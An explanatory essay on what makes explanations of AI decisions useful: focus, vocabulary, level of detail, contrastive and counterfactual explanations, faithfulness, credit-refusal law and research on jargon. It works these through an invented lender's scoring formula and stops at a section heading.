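# What makes an explanation of an AI system useful to people: focus, vocabulary and level of detail

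## What must an explanation do to be useful to a person?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that studies how computer systems can give people reasons for their results. A result may be a diagnosis, a chess move, a mathematical proof or a refused loan. The people may be engineers looking for a bug, doctors deciding whether to follow a recommendation, or members of the public who want to know why they were turned down.

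Researchers have not agreed on what an explanation is. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares four earlier definitions and proposes defining an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to someone's understanding of a thing. That someone represents a target group, and the explanation has a context and a goal. Under such a definition, the same explanation can succeed with one recipient (the person who asks for or receives it) and fail with another.

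In a short workshop paper, *Requirements for Conceptual Representations of Explanations* (2017), the computer scientist Helmut Horacek set three requirements for an explanation. It must serve the purpose of the request (focus), use terms that its audience knows (audience vocabulary), and give a suitable level of detail (granularity). The paper reports no experiments, so its only support for these requirements is Horacek's reasoning.

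### A lender that refuses loans

An invented lender computes

> score = 2 × income (in thousands) − debt ratio (in percent) + 4 × years in current job

and refuses every score below 40. The debt ratio is the share of income that goes on debt payments. One applicant has an income of 30,000, a debt ratio of 50 percent and five years in her job. Her score is 60 − 50 + 20 = 30, which is ten points short, and she asks why the lender refused her.

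Real lenders look at similar things. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sample refusal notices, in *Appendix C to Part 1002*, list reasons that include insufficient income, excessive obligations in relation to income, and length of employment. Unlike most real lenders, the invented one hides nothing, so anyone can work out what would have changed the outcome. With the other two figures unchanged, the applicant would have passed with an income of 35,000, a debt ratio of 40 percent, or seven and a half years in her job.

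### Focus, vocabulary and detail

Suppose the lender replies, "Our score combines three factors that help to predict repayment, and we review it every year." This may all be true, but it is about the score, and the applicant asked about her own refusal. Horacek thinks content like this, which is somehow related to what the recipient expects, is of little help. If a system cannot put together a proper answer, he would prefer it to offer partial information or second-best evidence.

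Or suppose the lender writes, "The weighted sum of your feature vector lies below the decision threshold." Most applicants wouldn't know these terms, but a clerk could easily explain that the feature vector is the applicant's three figures and the threshold is the pass mark. Horacek sets such cases aside because techniques for generating text can bridge the gap between expert and novice wording, at least to some degree. His vocabulary requirement addresses the harder case of machines that solve a problem in a fundamentally different way from people, so that human concepts play no part in the method and may be impossible to find inside it. He gives the example of the Go program that beat the human champion, which could not document its play in terms that matter to human players because it had no explicit representation of most of the game's concepts.

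A machine can work without these concepts because its internal representation, the form in which it holds the information it works with, need not contain them. The lender's representation consists of three named quantities, three weights and a pass mark. Each piece has an ordinary name that an explanation can use. A neural network is a program that computes its output through many simple sums, using weights that no person chose. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The sums are arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, forms weighted sums, applies a simple rule such as turning negative results into zero, and passes on the new list. The list a layer computes for one input is called its activation.

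Now let the lender replace its formula with a very small network. For this applicant the first layer computes two numbers:

- 0.5 × income − 0.2 × debt ratio + 1 × years = 15 − 10 + 5 = 10
- −0.1 × income + 0.3 × debt ratio − 2 × years = −3 + 15 − 10 = 2

The last layer computes 4 × 10 − 5 × 2 = 30, so she gets the same score and the same refusal. The activation of the first layer is the list (10, 2). If the lender reported this list to her, it would be accurate, but no clerk could translate it. The 10 goes up with income and time in the job and down with debt, and lenders have no word for that mixture. A patient reader could still trace two numbers back to the inputs, but networks in practical use compute thousands at each of many layers. Horacek concluded in 2017 that a network offers "virtually nothing" to build an explanation on, apart from its inputs and outputs. This conclusion rests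 on his paper's main argument, that the way a system represents its problem limits what it can explain, however well the explanation is written.

An explanation can give too little detail or too much. "You did not reach the required score" gives too little. A letter that sets out all three weights, the repayment records the lender used to estimate them, and the payslips behind the income figure gives too much. According to Horacek, too little detail leaves the recipient with nothing to use, while too much makes an explanation long, boring and eventually incomprehensible.

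Legal authorities have addressed both too little and too much detail in explanations of credit decisions. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a creditor may not explain a refusal merely by saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the official comments add that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. In Europe, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The invented lender's formula is also an algorithm, but it is so short that some applicants would be glad to have it. How much detail is too much depends on the system as well as the recipient.

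An adequate letter might read, "We refused your application because debt payments take up 50 percent of your income. With your present income and time in your job, we would have accepted you at 40 percent or less." This answers her question in two sentences, using words she knows. The European judges suggested something similar, which was to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

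Naming debt in the letter was still a choice, since another 5,000 of income would have closed the gap just as well. Under the CFPB's comments, a lender can pick the principal reasons in several ways. One is to take the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who only just passed. A letter based on another method might list a different factor and still be true.

### Five kinds of request

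Whether an explanation is focused depends on what the recipient wants. Horacek distinguishes five kinds of explanation, and the lender can provide an example of each.

1. A line of reasoning sets out the steps from the data to the result, usually so that the recipient can decide whether to trust it. Income gives 60 points, debt takes away 50, the job adds 20, and the total of 30 is below 40.
2. A hypothetical inquiry comes from someone who expected or wanted a different result: "Why no loan, when I have been in the same job for five years?" The answer is that the job did earn her 20 points and she needed 30 from it. Horacek wants the essential reason here, because the preferred result may have failed on some small detail, or the system may never have examined it.
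3. A justification of a category names what put a case into its class. If the lender also sorted applicants into low and high risk, it might say that she is high risk because debt takes half her income. Horacek again values the essential factors over a full list, partly because the right factor may clear up the misconception that prompted the request.
4. A decision preference compares a case with its closest competitor. Say the lender can afford one more loan and gives it to a man with the same income and the same time in his job, but a debt ratio of 35 percent. He scores 45, and the whole difference between them is 15 points of debt.
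5. A calculation deals with the effect of a quantity. Horacek prefers simple ranges, with a word on where they come from, to the full arithmetic: at her income and job history, any debt ratio above 40 percent means refusal.

*Why Not?* (2026), a paper on mission planning, has since given hypothetical inquiries a stricter form. When someone asks why a plan leaves an item out, the software forces the item in and looks for a minimal set of constraints that now make the plan impossible. Minimal means that removing any one of them would make the plan possible again. This set gives Horacek's "essential reasons" in a form that a program can check.

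He deliberately leaves out explanations of the problem-solving strategy itself, because almost no system represents how its strategy works. The lender's formula doesn't either, so it contains no answer for an applicant who asks why one year in a job should count for as much as 2,000 of income.

### Two later lists

Ehud Reiter, who studies programs that write text from data, argues in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI* (2019) that an explanation should have a purpose, suit its audience, form a narrative, and be open about uncertainty and poor data. Purpose and audience match Horacek's focus and vocabulary fairly closely. Reiter doesn't list level of detail separately, but narrative partly covers it, since he defines a narrative as a small selection of messages joined by causal or argumentative links. He also adds uncertainty, which Horacek's list lacks. If the applicant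 had guessed at her debt payments, Reiter would want the letter to mention that the score depends on a guess.

One of Reiter's cases shows why dividing people into experts and laypeople is the wrong approach. He helped evaluate explanations from a system that classified leaves, and showed them to an ecology professor. The professor struggled with some of them because the system relied on features he did not normally use to classify leaves. Simpler words would hardly have helped, since he knew more about leaves than the people who built the system. This is a mild form of Horacek's hard case, because the features at least had names.

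Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, judge an explanation by the role it has to play, what its audience knows, and what the system can report. In their account, the audience's knowledge determines both vocabulary and level of detail. Their main example is a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that it hit the wall to save a life, and the court wants to know which rules produced the decision so that it can assign responsibility. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation made for one of these roles useless for the others. That seems too strong, since a court working out who is to blame may also need the developer's account, but the three are clearly asking for different things.

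### Truth is a separate matter

An explanation can meet all three of Horacek's requirements and still be false. Suppose the lender writes, "Your income is below our minimum of 35,000." This answers the applicant's question in familiar words and at a sensible length. But the lender has no minimum income. Someone with her income and job history and a debt ratio of 30 percent would score 50 and get the loan. The error is hard to notice because raising her income to 35,000 would bring her score up to 40 and get her the loan. She would also conclude that paying off debt wouldn't help, although a debt ratio of 40 percent would have been enough.

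Public bodies treat clarity and accuracy as separate requirements. The US standards agency, NIST (2021), has one principle that users should be able to understand an explanation and another that the explanation should correctly reflect how the system generated its output. The two can conflict in credit decisions, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) puts accuracy first. A creditor that scored the age of an applicant's car must give that as the reason, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to credit.

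*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) uses two terms from formal logic to describe how truthful an explanation is. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is the extent to which it covers the whole system ("the whole truth"). The adequate letter about debt is sound but very incomplete. If the lender claimed to refuse everyone with an income under 35,000 or a debt ratio over 40 percent, its explanation would be less sound, because its actual formula lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. Some authors define completeness differently. In *Why Not?*, an explanation is complete once the constraints it cites are enough to prove the plan impossible, however much of the model it leaves out.

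Reiter is willing to trade some soundness for clarity. His example is a model that estimates a 6 percent chance of lung cancer within six years for a 67-year-old man who has smoked a pack a day for 50 years. The most accurate explanation lists the inputs and the result. Reiter thinks people will probably understand better if they read that the man may develop cancer because he smokes, even though he has no family history of it. The model doesn't make that contrast, since it combines the numbers without classifying them as good or bad news.

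An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and an explanation can be sound without being faithful. Suppose the lender automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, and refuses the applicant for that reason. A clerk then looks up her score and writes to her that she got 30 points and needed 40. Both figures are correct, but neither had anything to do with the refusal. Under the CFPB's comments, a creditor that refuses someone because of an automatic-denial factor must disclose that factor.

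In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people to produce similar ones for another model's decisions. Training makes the generator's explanations sound right, but nothing ties them to what the other model did. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes testing for faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

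Gilpin and colleagues rate the need for faithfulness as high for developers and regulators, medium for users, and low for the people a decision affects. They equate faithfulness with completeness, and in that sense the low rating is reasonable, since a refused applicant doesn't need to know the three weights. If the rating meant that she doesn't need to know the real reason, it would excuse the letter about the minimum income.

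An explanation can also be true when the system it explains is faulty. Gilpin and colleagues mention models that diagnose cancer from medical images, where a map of the pixels that mattered may highlight the name of the hospital. Such a map is accurate, but the model is at fault because it has learned to base its diagnosis on where the image was taken.

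## How does the purpose of a request decide what an explanation should contain?

An applicant who asks why she was refused a loan may want to know why her friend got one, why the same lender accepted her last year, or what she has to change before she applies again. Her score is the same in each case, but a good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another.

### Why this rather than that?

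Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and argues that context determines which question the words express. He divides a why-question into three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class contains the topic and its alternatives. The relevance relation is the kind of reason the speaker wants, such as a cause or a function.

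The alternative that a questioner has in mind is the contrast case, which philosophers also call a foil. The standard example is "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress is on "Adam", the question is why he, and not someone else, ate it, and if the stress is on "apple", the question is why he chose that over the other fruit. "He was hungry" doesn't answer the second question.

Some philosophers doubt that every why-question involves a contrast. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* replies that even the plain question about Adam can be paraphrased as a contrastive one, and *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions* (2022) argues that the plain and contrastive readings, properly understood, are equivalent. This dispute matters little to a lender, because "Why did you refuse me?" easily becomes "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?" The harder problem is finding out which acceptance the applicant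 is thinking of.

The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a test for contrastive answers in 1990, the difference condition. To explain why the lender refused her and not her friend, the answer must cite a cause of her refusal that has no counterpart in the friend's case. With the invented lender, anyone can check this by arithmetic. Each factor's share of the difference between two scores is

> weight × (her figure − the figure in the contrast case)

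where the weights are 2 for income in thousands, −1 for debt ratio and 4 for years in the job. Her own figures are 30, 50 and 5, which give 30 points against a pass mark of 40.

| Contrast case | Income | Debt | Job | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her friend (30, 35, 5), who scored 45 | 0 | −15 | 0 | −15 | Debt |
| Her own application last year (37, 50, 4), which scored 40 | −14 | 0 | +4 | −10 | Income |

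Debt lowers her score by 50 points in both comparisons, but the second answer should leave it out because her debt ratio was just as high when the lender accepted her.

Lipton's condition is less decisive when the contrast case differs in several ways. Suppose a neighbour with an income of 36,000, a debt ratio of 44 percent and three years in his job scored exactly 40. Compared with him, she loses 12 points on income and 6 on debt but gains 8 on her job, so both income and debt meet the condition. One way to choose between them is to swap in the neighbour's figures one at a time. His income would have raised her score to 42 and got her the loan, while his debt ratio would have raised it only to 36.

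Van Fraassen's relevance relation has drawn more criticism than his contrast class. In his example, a tower's shadow spoils a terrace at teatime. The owner explains the length of the shadow by the height of the tower, while a housemaid explains the height of the tower by the owner's wish for its shadow to fall on that terrace. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) repeats an old complaint that van Fraassen never analyses what makes a reason relevant. Without some restriction on what counts as relevant, a lender could cite an applicant's star sign to anyone who believes in astrology. Most later accounts require an explanation to cite a cause. The housemaid's explanation can meet this requirement, since the owner's wish for a shadow determined the tower's height.

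In van Fraassen's theory, a question can presuppose something false, and the proper response is then a correction. This matters for software that explains decisions. If an applicant asks why the lender insists on an income of 35,000 and the lender has no such rule, she needs to be told so. A program that instead explained the weight given to income would confirm her mistake.

### What the recipient already knows

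Even when the contrast case is settled, a decision has far more causes than anyone wants to hear. The psychologist Denis Hilton argued in 1990 that people select among them by the ordinary rules of conversation, which the philosopher Paul Grice had set out in 1975. Under Grice's maxims, a cooperative speaker gives as much information as the exchange needs and no more (quantity), says only what she has good reason to believe (quality), is relevant (relation), and is clear and orderly (manner). On Hilton's view, an explanation should therefore give the cause the question is about and leave out whatever the listener already assumes.

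Each of the lender's bad letters breaks a different maxim. General remarks about how the score works break the maxim of relation, the term "feature vector" breaks manner, the bundle of payslips breaks quantity, and the fictitious minimum income breaks quality. Horacek's focus, vocabulary and granularity correspond roughly to relation, manner and quantity, but he has no counterpart to quality.

Two computer scientists have turned "what the listener takes for granted" into mathematics. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each one that shows how it depends on others. A situation is a model together with values for everything that the model leaves to outside factors. The recipient's knowledge is then a set K, containing every situation that she considers possible. In the version that Harding and colleagues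 discuss, a statement X = x explains a fact relative to K if four conditions hold:

1. The fact is true in every situation in K, so the recipient knows that it happened.
2. X = x is an actual cause of the fact in every situation in K where X = x is true.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets condition 2.
4. X = x is false in at least one situation in K, so the recipient didn't already know it.

An actual cause is, roughly, something without which the fact would not have occurred. When there is a backup cause, this test may require holding certain other factors fixed. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest. If either match is enough to burn it down, each match is still an actual cause, and naming one arsonist explains the fire. If the fire takes both matches, Halpern and Pearl think the explanation has to name both arsonists, because naming one would only send the questioner looking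 for the accomplice. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) reaches the same conclusions about a fire whose possible causes are lightning and a dropped match.

Halpern and Pearl borrow another example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of working in asbestos manufacturing. A listener may already know about his job or that asbestos causes cancer, and needs to be told whichever of the two they don't know. Halpern and Pearl therefore allow an explanation to include part of the causal model as well as particular facts.

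The refused applicant is in the second position. She knows her income, her debts and how long she has had her job, so "debt payments take up 50 percent of your income" mostly repeats what she knows. She doesn't know the model, so the useful half of the letter is "we would have accepted you at 40 percent or less". A loan officer who knows the formula but hasn't opened her file would instead need the 50 percent figure.

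*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adapts Halpern and Pearl's definition to contrast cases just by replacing ordinary causes with contrastive ones.

Harding and colleagues think the definition is too strict, and they give good counterexamples. In one, a house has burned down. Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been a drought, but he doesn't know which of the two starts fires. If the roof alone was responsible, "It had a thatched roof" is the right answer, but it fails condition 4 because Bob already knew about the roof. It also fails condition 2 because he considers it possible that roofs have nothing to do with fires.

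In another example, Bob finds that someone has drunk his milk, and two of his roommates are guilty. Either name alone would account for the missing milk, so condition 3 rules out an answer that names both. But Bob needs both names because he wants to know whom to confront.

Under the more recent definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), something the recipient already knew can still be an explanation, though a trivial one. This partly addresses the problem by softening condition 4, but "trivial" seems the wrong word for an answer from which Bob learns what burned the house down.

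### What the recipient will do with the answer

Harding and colleagues keep the requirement that an explanation cite an actual cause and drop conditions 2 to 4. They expect novelty and brevity to emerge anyway when a speaker tries to be useful. Their model has three stages. A literal listener hears "because X" and rules out every situation in which X was not a cause. A speaker works out what this listener would do after each true answer, and tends to choose the answer with the best results, less a cost for answers that are long or hard to follow. A second listener takes into account that the speaker chose her words in this way. The value of an explanation is then

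> goodness = expected reward of acting after the explanation − expected reward of acting without it

In their fire example, Bob's own roof is thatched, and he is wondering whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: thatch causes fires, drought does, it takes both, or either is enough. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires, and −1 otherwise. In fact it takes both, so his friend Alice can truthfully cite the thatch or the drought. Each answer rules out exactly one possibility, so the two are equally informative. The thatch is more useful to mention because his decision depends on it.

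Under the model's equations, hearing a true cause can even leave Bob slightly worse off than hearing nothing. The equations let Bob make mistakes, with a parameter for how reliably he picks the better option. If this parameter is 1 and he takes Alice's words literally, the probability that he replaces the roof is 73 percent after hearing about the thatch, 62 percent if she says nothing, and 58 percent after hearing about the drought. These figures depend on the invented rewards, and a perfectly rational Bob would replace the roof in all three cases.

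This account also reinterprets an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher Norwood Hanson. After a fatal carriage accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen concluded that explanations have no common core. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of the same causal story, and that the decision the audience faces is what matters. If the physician had seen the crash and a court asked her whether the driver was distracted, describing the internal injuries would not help the court.

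Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, apply this idea to software. They draw on the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who describes explaining as communication that has to supply only the knowledge the recipient requests. In one of their examples, a neural network scores how similar two pictures are, but nobody can follow how it reaches the score. They suggest that showing the user both pictures can be a sufficient explanation, because she can then judge the similarity herself. That seems right for a user who wants to check the result, but it wouldn't help one who wants to know why this pair scored higher than another.

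Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do, and Harding and colleagues suggest assuming that he wants to be able to change the outcome and citing the factor that would most often let him do so. Suppose one house in ten has a thatched roof and six summers in ten are dry. If a fire needs both thatch and drought, changing the roof makes a difference in every dry summer, or 60 percent of the time, while changing the weather makes a difference only to the 10 percent of houses with thatch, so the speaker should mention the roof. If either is enough, changing the roof makes a difference only in the 40 percent of summers that aren't dry, while changing the weather makes a difference to the 90 percent of houses without thatch, so she should mention the drought. In earlier experiments, people also tended to cite the unusual cause when an outcome needed both and the usual one when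 either was enough.

In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations* (2015), Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked people to rate three types of explanation, and varied the judgments these people expected to make later. A formal explanation names the category a thing belongs to (it has stripes because it is a zebra), a mechanistic one describes what produced the feature, and a teleological one describes what the feature is for. In both studies, ratings of an explanation rose when it rested on the relationship people would need for the coming judgment. These ratings show that purpose affects which explanation people prefer, but not whether the preferred explanation improved their later judgments. Chin-Parker and Bradner (2010) studied people giving explanations, and found that a change in the background changed the style of explanation they produced.

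### The smallest change that would have been enough

If the applicant simply wants a loan next time, she needs to know what to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 that automated decisions should come with counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to a person's data that would have produced the result she wanted. If x is her data, f the decision rule and y′ the result she wants, the explanation is the x′ that solves

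> minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

where d measures the distance between two sets of data. In practice they let a computer minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), and raise λ until the result is close enough to y′. The search only needs to know what f returns for each attempt, so it also works for a neural network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

No search is necessary with the lender's formula. She is 10 points short, so the required change in any single factor is 10 divided by its weight. She would have got the loan with 5,000 more income, 10 percentage points less debt or 2.5 more years in the job.

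Which of these changes is smallest depends on how they are measured. In the formula's units they are 5 for income, 10 for debt ratio and 2.5 for time in the job, so the job change is smallest, but only because the formula counts income in thousands and time in years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by a measure of how much the factor typically varies between people. If income typically varies by 8,000, debt ratio by 20 points and time in the job by 4 years, the changes come to 0.63, 0.5 and 0.63, and the debt change is smallest. The lender's letter about debt depends on a choice like this, which the applicant never sees.

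The formula also doesn't account for what she is able to do. She can't speed up her 2.5 years, though she may be able to pay off a loan. She could also combine changes, since an income of 33,000 with a debt ratio of 46 percent comes to exactly 40 points. Because people can't make every change, Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, used a program that looks for realistic and feasible ones. They also mention an earlier experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), in which several counterfactuals improved people's understanding and satisfaction.

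She wants to use a counterfactual about a past decision to change a future one. Harding and colleagues note that this assumes the causal relationships will stay the same. The invented lender reviews its score every year. If it raises the pass mark to 45 while she is paying down her debt to 40 percent, it will refuse her again, even though its explanation of the first refusal was true.

A counterfactual does not suit every purpose. Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to "Why?", "Why not?", "How to?" and "What if?" for a decision tree, a model that reaches its result through a series of branching tests. Plain "Why?" answers gave people the best understanding of how the model worked.

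### What two legal rules ask for

Regulation B, the US rule on equal access to credit, requires a creditor's statement of reasons for refusing credit to be specific and to give the principal reason or reasons. Under the official comments, the creditor may pick these reasons by comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants instead of with those who only just passed.

These two methods use different contrast cases, so they can give different main reasons, and a letter stating either one would comply with the rule. Suppose the people who only just pass have an average income of 33,000, a debt ratio of 38 percent and three years in their job. Compared with them, the applicant loses 6 points on income and 12 on debt, so the main reason is debt. Now suppose the averages for all applicants are 40,000, 40 percent and four years. Compared with those averages, she loses 20 points on income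 and 10 on debt, so the main reason is income.

The comments don't require the creditor to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The creditor can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. So the lender could write only "debt payments in relation to income". She would know which factor to look at, but not how much it would have to change for her to get a loan.

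European law requires explanations for a different purpose, which is to help people respond to automated decisions about them. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, the Austrian phone contract case of February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in light of people's GDPR rights to express their view of a decision and to contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the decision. The court therefore accepted neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step as an explanation. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If it objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the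 interests on both sides.

The kind of counterfactual the judges suggested may not be enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. Suppose the lender's records wrongly give the applicant three years in her job, so her score is 22. The counterfactual for debt is then a ratio of 32 percent. This is correct for the data the lender used, but she couldn't detect the error from it. She could see the error in a list of the three figures in her file, although the list wouldn't tell her how to qualify.

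### Can a well-chosen reason mislead?

When an explanation gives only one of several reasons, people naturally draw conclusions about the others. In an example from Harding and colleagues, Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he forgot the week before, and Charlie is cross. Bob asks Alice why, and she says "because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was part of it, but he can now safely conclude that the birthday didn't matter, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had.

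Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference from explanation*, ran two experiments on what listeners infer from the cause an explanation cites. When participants knew how the causes combined, they inferred whether the cited cause was normal or unusual. When they knew whether the cited cause was normal, they inferred how the causes combined.

The inference is sound when the speaker chose her words with the listener's needs in mind. But a lender's software may have picked debt because of how it measures distance. An applicant who interprets the letter as Bob interprets Alice's remark will conclude that her income was fine, or that debt carries the most weight in the formula, although the letter contains neither claim.

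Xuan and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake. They recruited 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, and showed them predictions of whether a person had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four types of explanation:

- a counterfactual, such as a statement that the prediction would have been low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30;
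- a chart of how important each factor was to the model overall;
- a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the factors;
- the complete model.

For each type of explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the counterfactual, the statement that could not be inferred was that BMI and glucose were the most influential factors in this person's result.

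Only 39 percent recognised that they couldn't infer this from the counterfactual, little better than the third expected from blind guessing among three answers. This was still significantly better than the result for any of the other three types. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for fewer than two of their eight answers. Only 53 percent judged the settled statement correctly from the counterfactual, against 85 percent from the plot, so some of the caution about counterfactuals may have been confusion. The comparison is also rough because the open statements differed between types.

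The study supports the worry that selective explanations mislead, but participants also made mistakes when they saw the complete model. They judged only 50 percent of the settled statements correctly, and they recognised what the model left open less often than they did with the counterfactual.

In Horacek's view, content that is merely related to a question is of little help, and a partial answer is better. The results for the importance chart suggest that related content can also do harm, because people take it for an answer to the question they asked. The chart describes the model as a whole, so for someone who asks about her own result it is related content, much like the lender's remarks about its three factors. Participants found the chart easy to understand, and 68 percent read it correctly. But many then concluded from it that a factor raised or lowered the risk, which it doesn't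 show, and they were more confident than those who avoided this mistake.

Van Fraassen's definitions help to tell the two apart. A partial answer is anything that follows from a full, direct answer. "The reason was your debts" is a partial answer because it follows from "The reason was that your debt payments take up half your income". "Our score combines three factors" does not follow from it. A partial answer can still mislead a recipient who takes it for the whole, as the counterfactual misled most participants in Xuan and colleagues' study. Xuan and colleagues propose pairing explanations that cover each other's gaps, such as a counterfactual and an importance chart, but they did not test such pairs. The lender could more simply add one sentence to its letter: "An income of 35,000 would also have been enough."

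## What happens when an explanation uses words its readers do not know?

The lender's letter about a "feature vector" and a "decision threshold" is hard to read, and it tells the applicant only that she did not reach the required score, which she could have guessed from the refusal. Experiments on scientific explanations suggest that she could still find the letter more satisfying than a version in plain words, because of the words she doesn't know.

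Earlier studies seemed to disagree about jargon, the specialised language of an expert group. Some found that it made explanations more satisfying, others that it made them less comprehensible. But these studies also differed in how good the explanations were, and in whether jargon was added to the plain text or replaced it. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, varied these conditions systematically in nine experiments with 6,698 people.

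### Adding jargon and replacing plain words

One of their topics was why some candy gives off light when crushed. A circular explanation only restates the fact: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A complete explanation gives the steps. Crushing hard sugar produces static electricity, which leads to discharges of energy, and this energy can be absorbed and then released as visible light. A minimal explanation gives only part of the mechanism.

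Every explanation also came in two versions with jargon. For the circular one, the "added" version kept the crushed candy and inserted the phrases "charged leptons collide" and "in the form of electromagnetic waves". The "replacement" version was about as long as the plain sentence but dropped the candy: "Because charged leptons collide, visible electromagnetic waves can be released." Participants rated how satisfying and how comprehensible explanations were on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average rating of the plain text and how much jargon changed it.

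| Explanation | Satisfaction, plain | Jargon added | Jargon as replacement | Comprehensibility, plain | Jargon added | Jargon as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | 4.25 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Minimal | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | 4.82 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | 5.23 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

The three changes of 0.10 or less are too small to distinguish from zero. Jargon made only the circular explanations more satisfying. Adding jargon to the better explanations made no clear difference to satisfaction, and replacing their plain words with jargon lowered it. Comprehensibility fell in five of the six comparisons. The exception was a circular explanation with added jargon, perhaps because the plain words were still there.

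Adding jargon did not make a bad explanation as satisfying as a good one. Readers rated the circular text with added jargon about 3.5 for satisfaction and the plain, complete text 4.4, though different people rated each text. All these figures are ratings, and Cruz and Lombrozo did not test what readers had understood.

### Why do unfamiliar words satisfy?

Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation when it is written in plain words, but assume that jargon fills the gap. In another of their explanations, scented candles supposedly cause bladder cancer by changing "base excision repair". A reader who has never heard of this term can still assume it connects the candles to the cancer.

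To test this idea, the researchers asked 1,014 people to what extent each explanation had gaps. People saw fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon, and their satisfaction with them rose by 0.80 points. With complete explanations, jargon had a weaker effect on perceived gaps and no clear effect on satisfaction. Jargon also made the writer sound more like an expert, but this does not seem to explain the rise in satisfaction, because it happened with complete explanations too.

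Some readers may have known the terms and learned something from them, so the next experiment scrambled the letters. In an explanation of why food waste produces greenhouse gases, "hydrolysis and acidogenesis" became "dryholysis and egenacidosis". Participants still found circular explanations more satisfying, and less full of gaps, when they contained the invented words. The invented words raised satisfaction by about 0.4 points, roughly half as much as real terms did, so real terms may have given some readers a little information. This comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments. Another experiment put invented terms such as "bensatonicity" into mock social media posts, with the same pattern of results.

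Cruz and Lombrozo don't conclude that these readers are irrational. A technical term can stand for knowledge that someone else has, and in several of the experiments jargon made people more inclined to seek an expert's advice. An applicant who took the lender's letter to an expert would be acting sensibly, but the expert could only tell her that her score was too low.

### What reduces the effect

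In one experiment, 1,026 people rated an explanation, spent at least 30 seconds answering a question about it, and then rated it again. For the explanation about candles, the question was how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. Only the complete explanations contained the answer. Jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by about 0.95 points before people answered the question and by about 0.55 points afterwards.

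Another 512 people read circular explanations and then wrote their own, which reduced the effect of jargon from about 1.1 points to about 0.5. These two experiments are better support than the ratings of gaps for the idea that jargon seems to fill a gap, because they made people confront what was missing. In both experiments, though, about half of the effect remained.

Writing also changed how people judged their own ability. Those who had read jargon expected to write better explanations than those who had read plain text. Among the 374 people whose explanations were good enough to analyse, only 22 percent of the explanations written after a jargon text contained any jargon. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. Those that kept the jargon scored 0.92 points higher than those based on plain text, but those that dropped it did not score clearly higher.

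Among writers who dropped the jargon, the ratings they predicted before writing had no detectable relation to the ratings they received. Their predictions after writing were weakly related to those ratings. People in every group underrated their own explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who read jargon to overrate theirs.

### Different content for novices and experts

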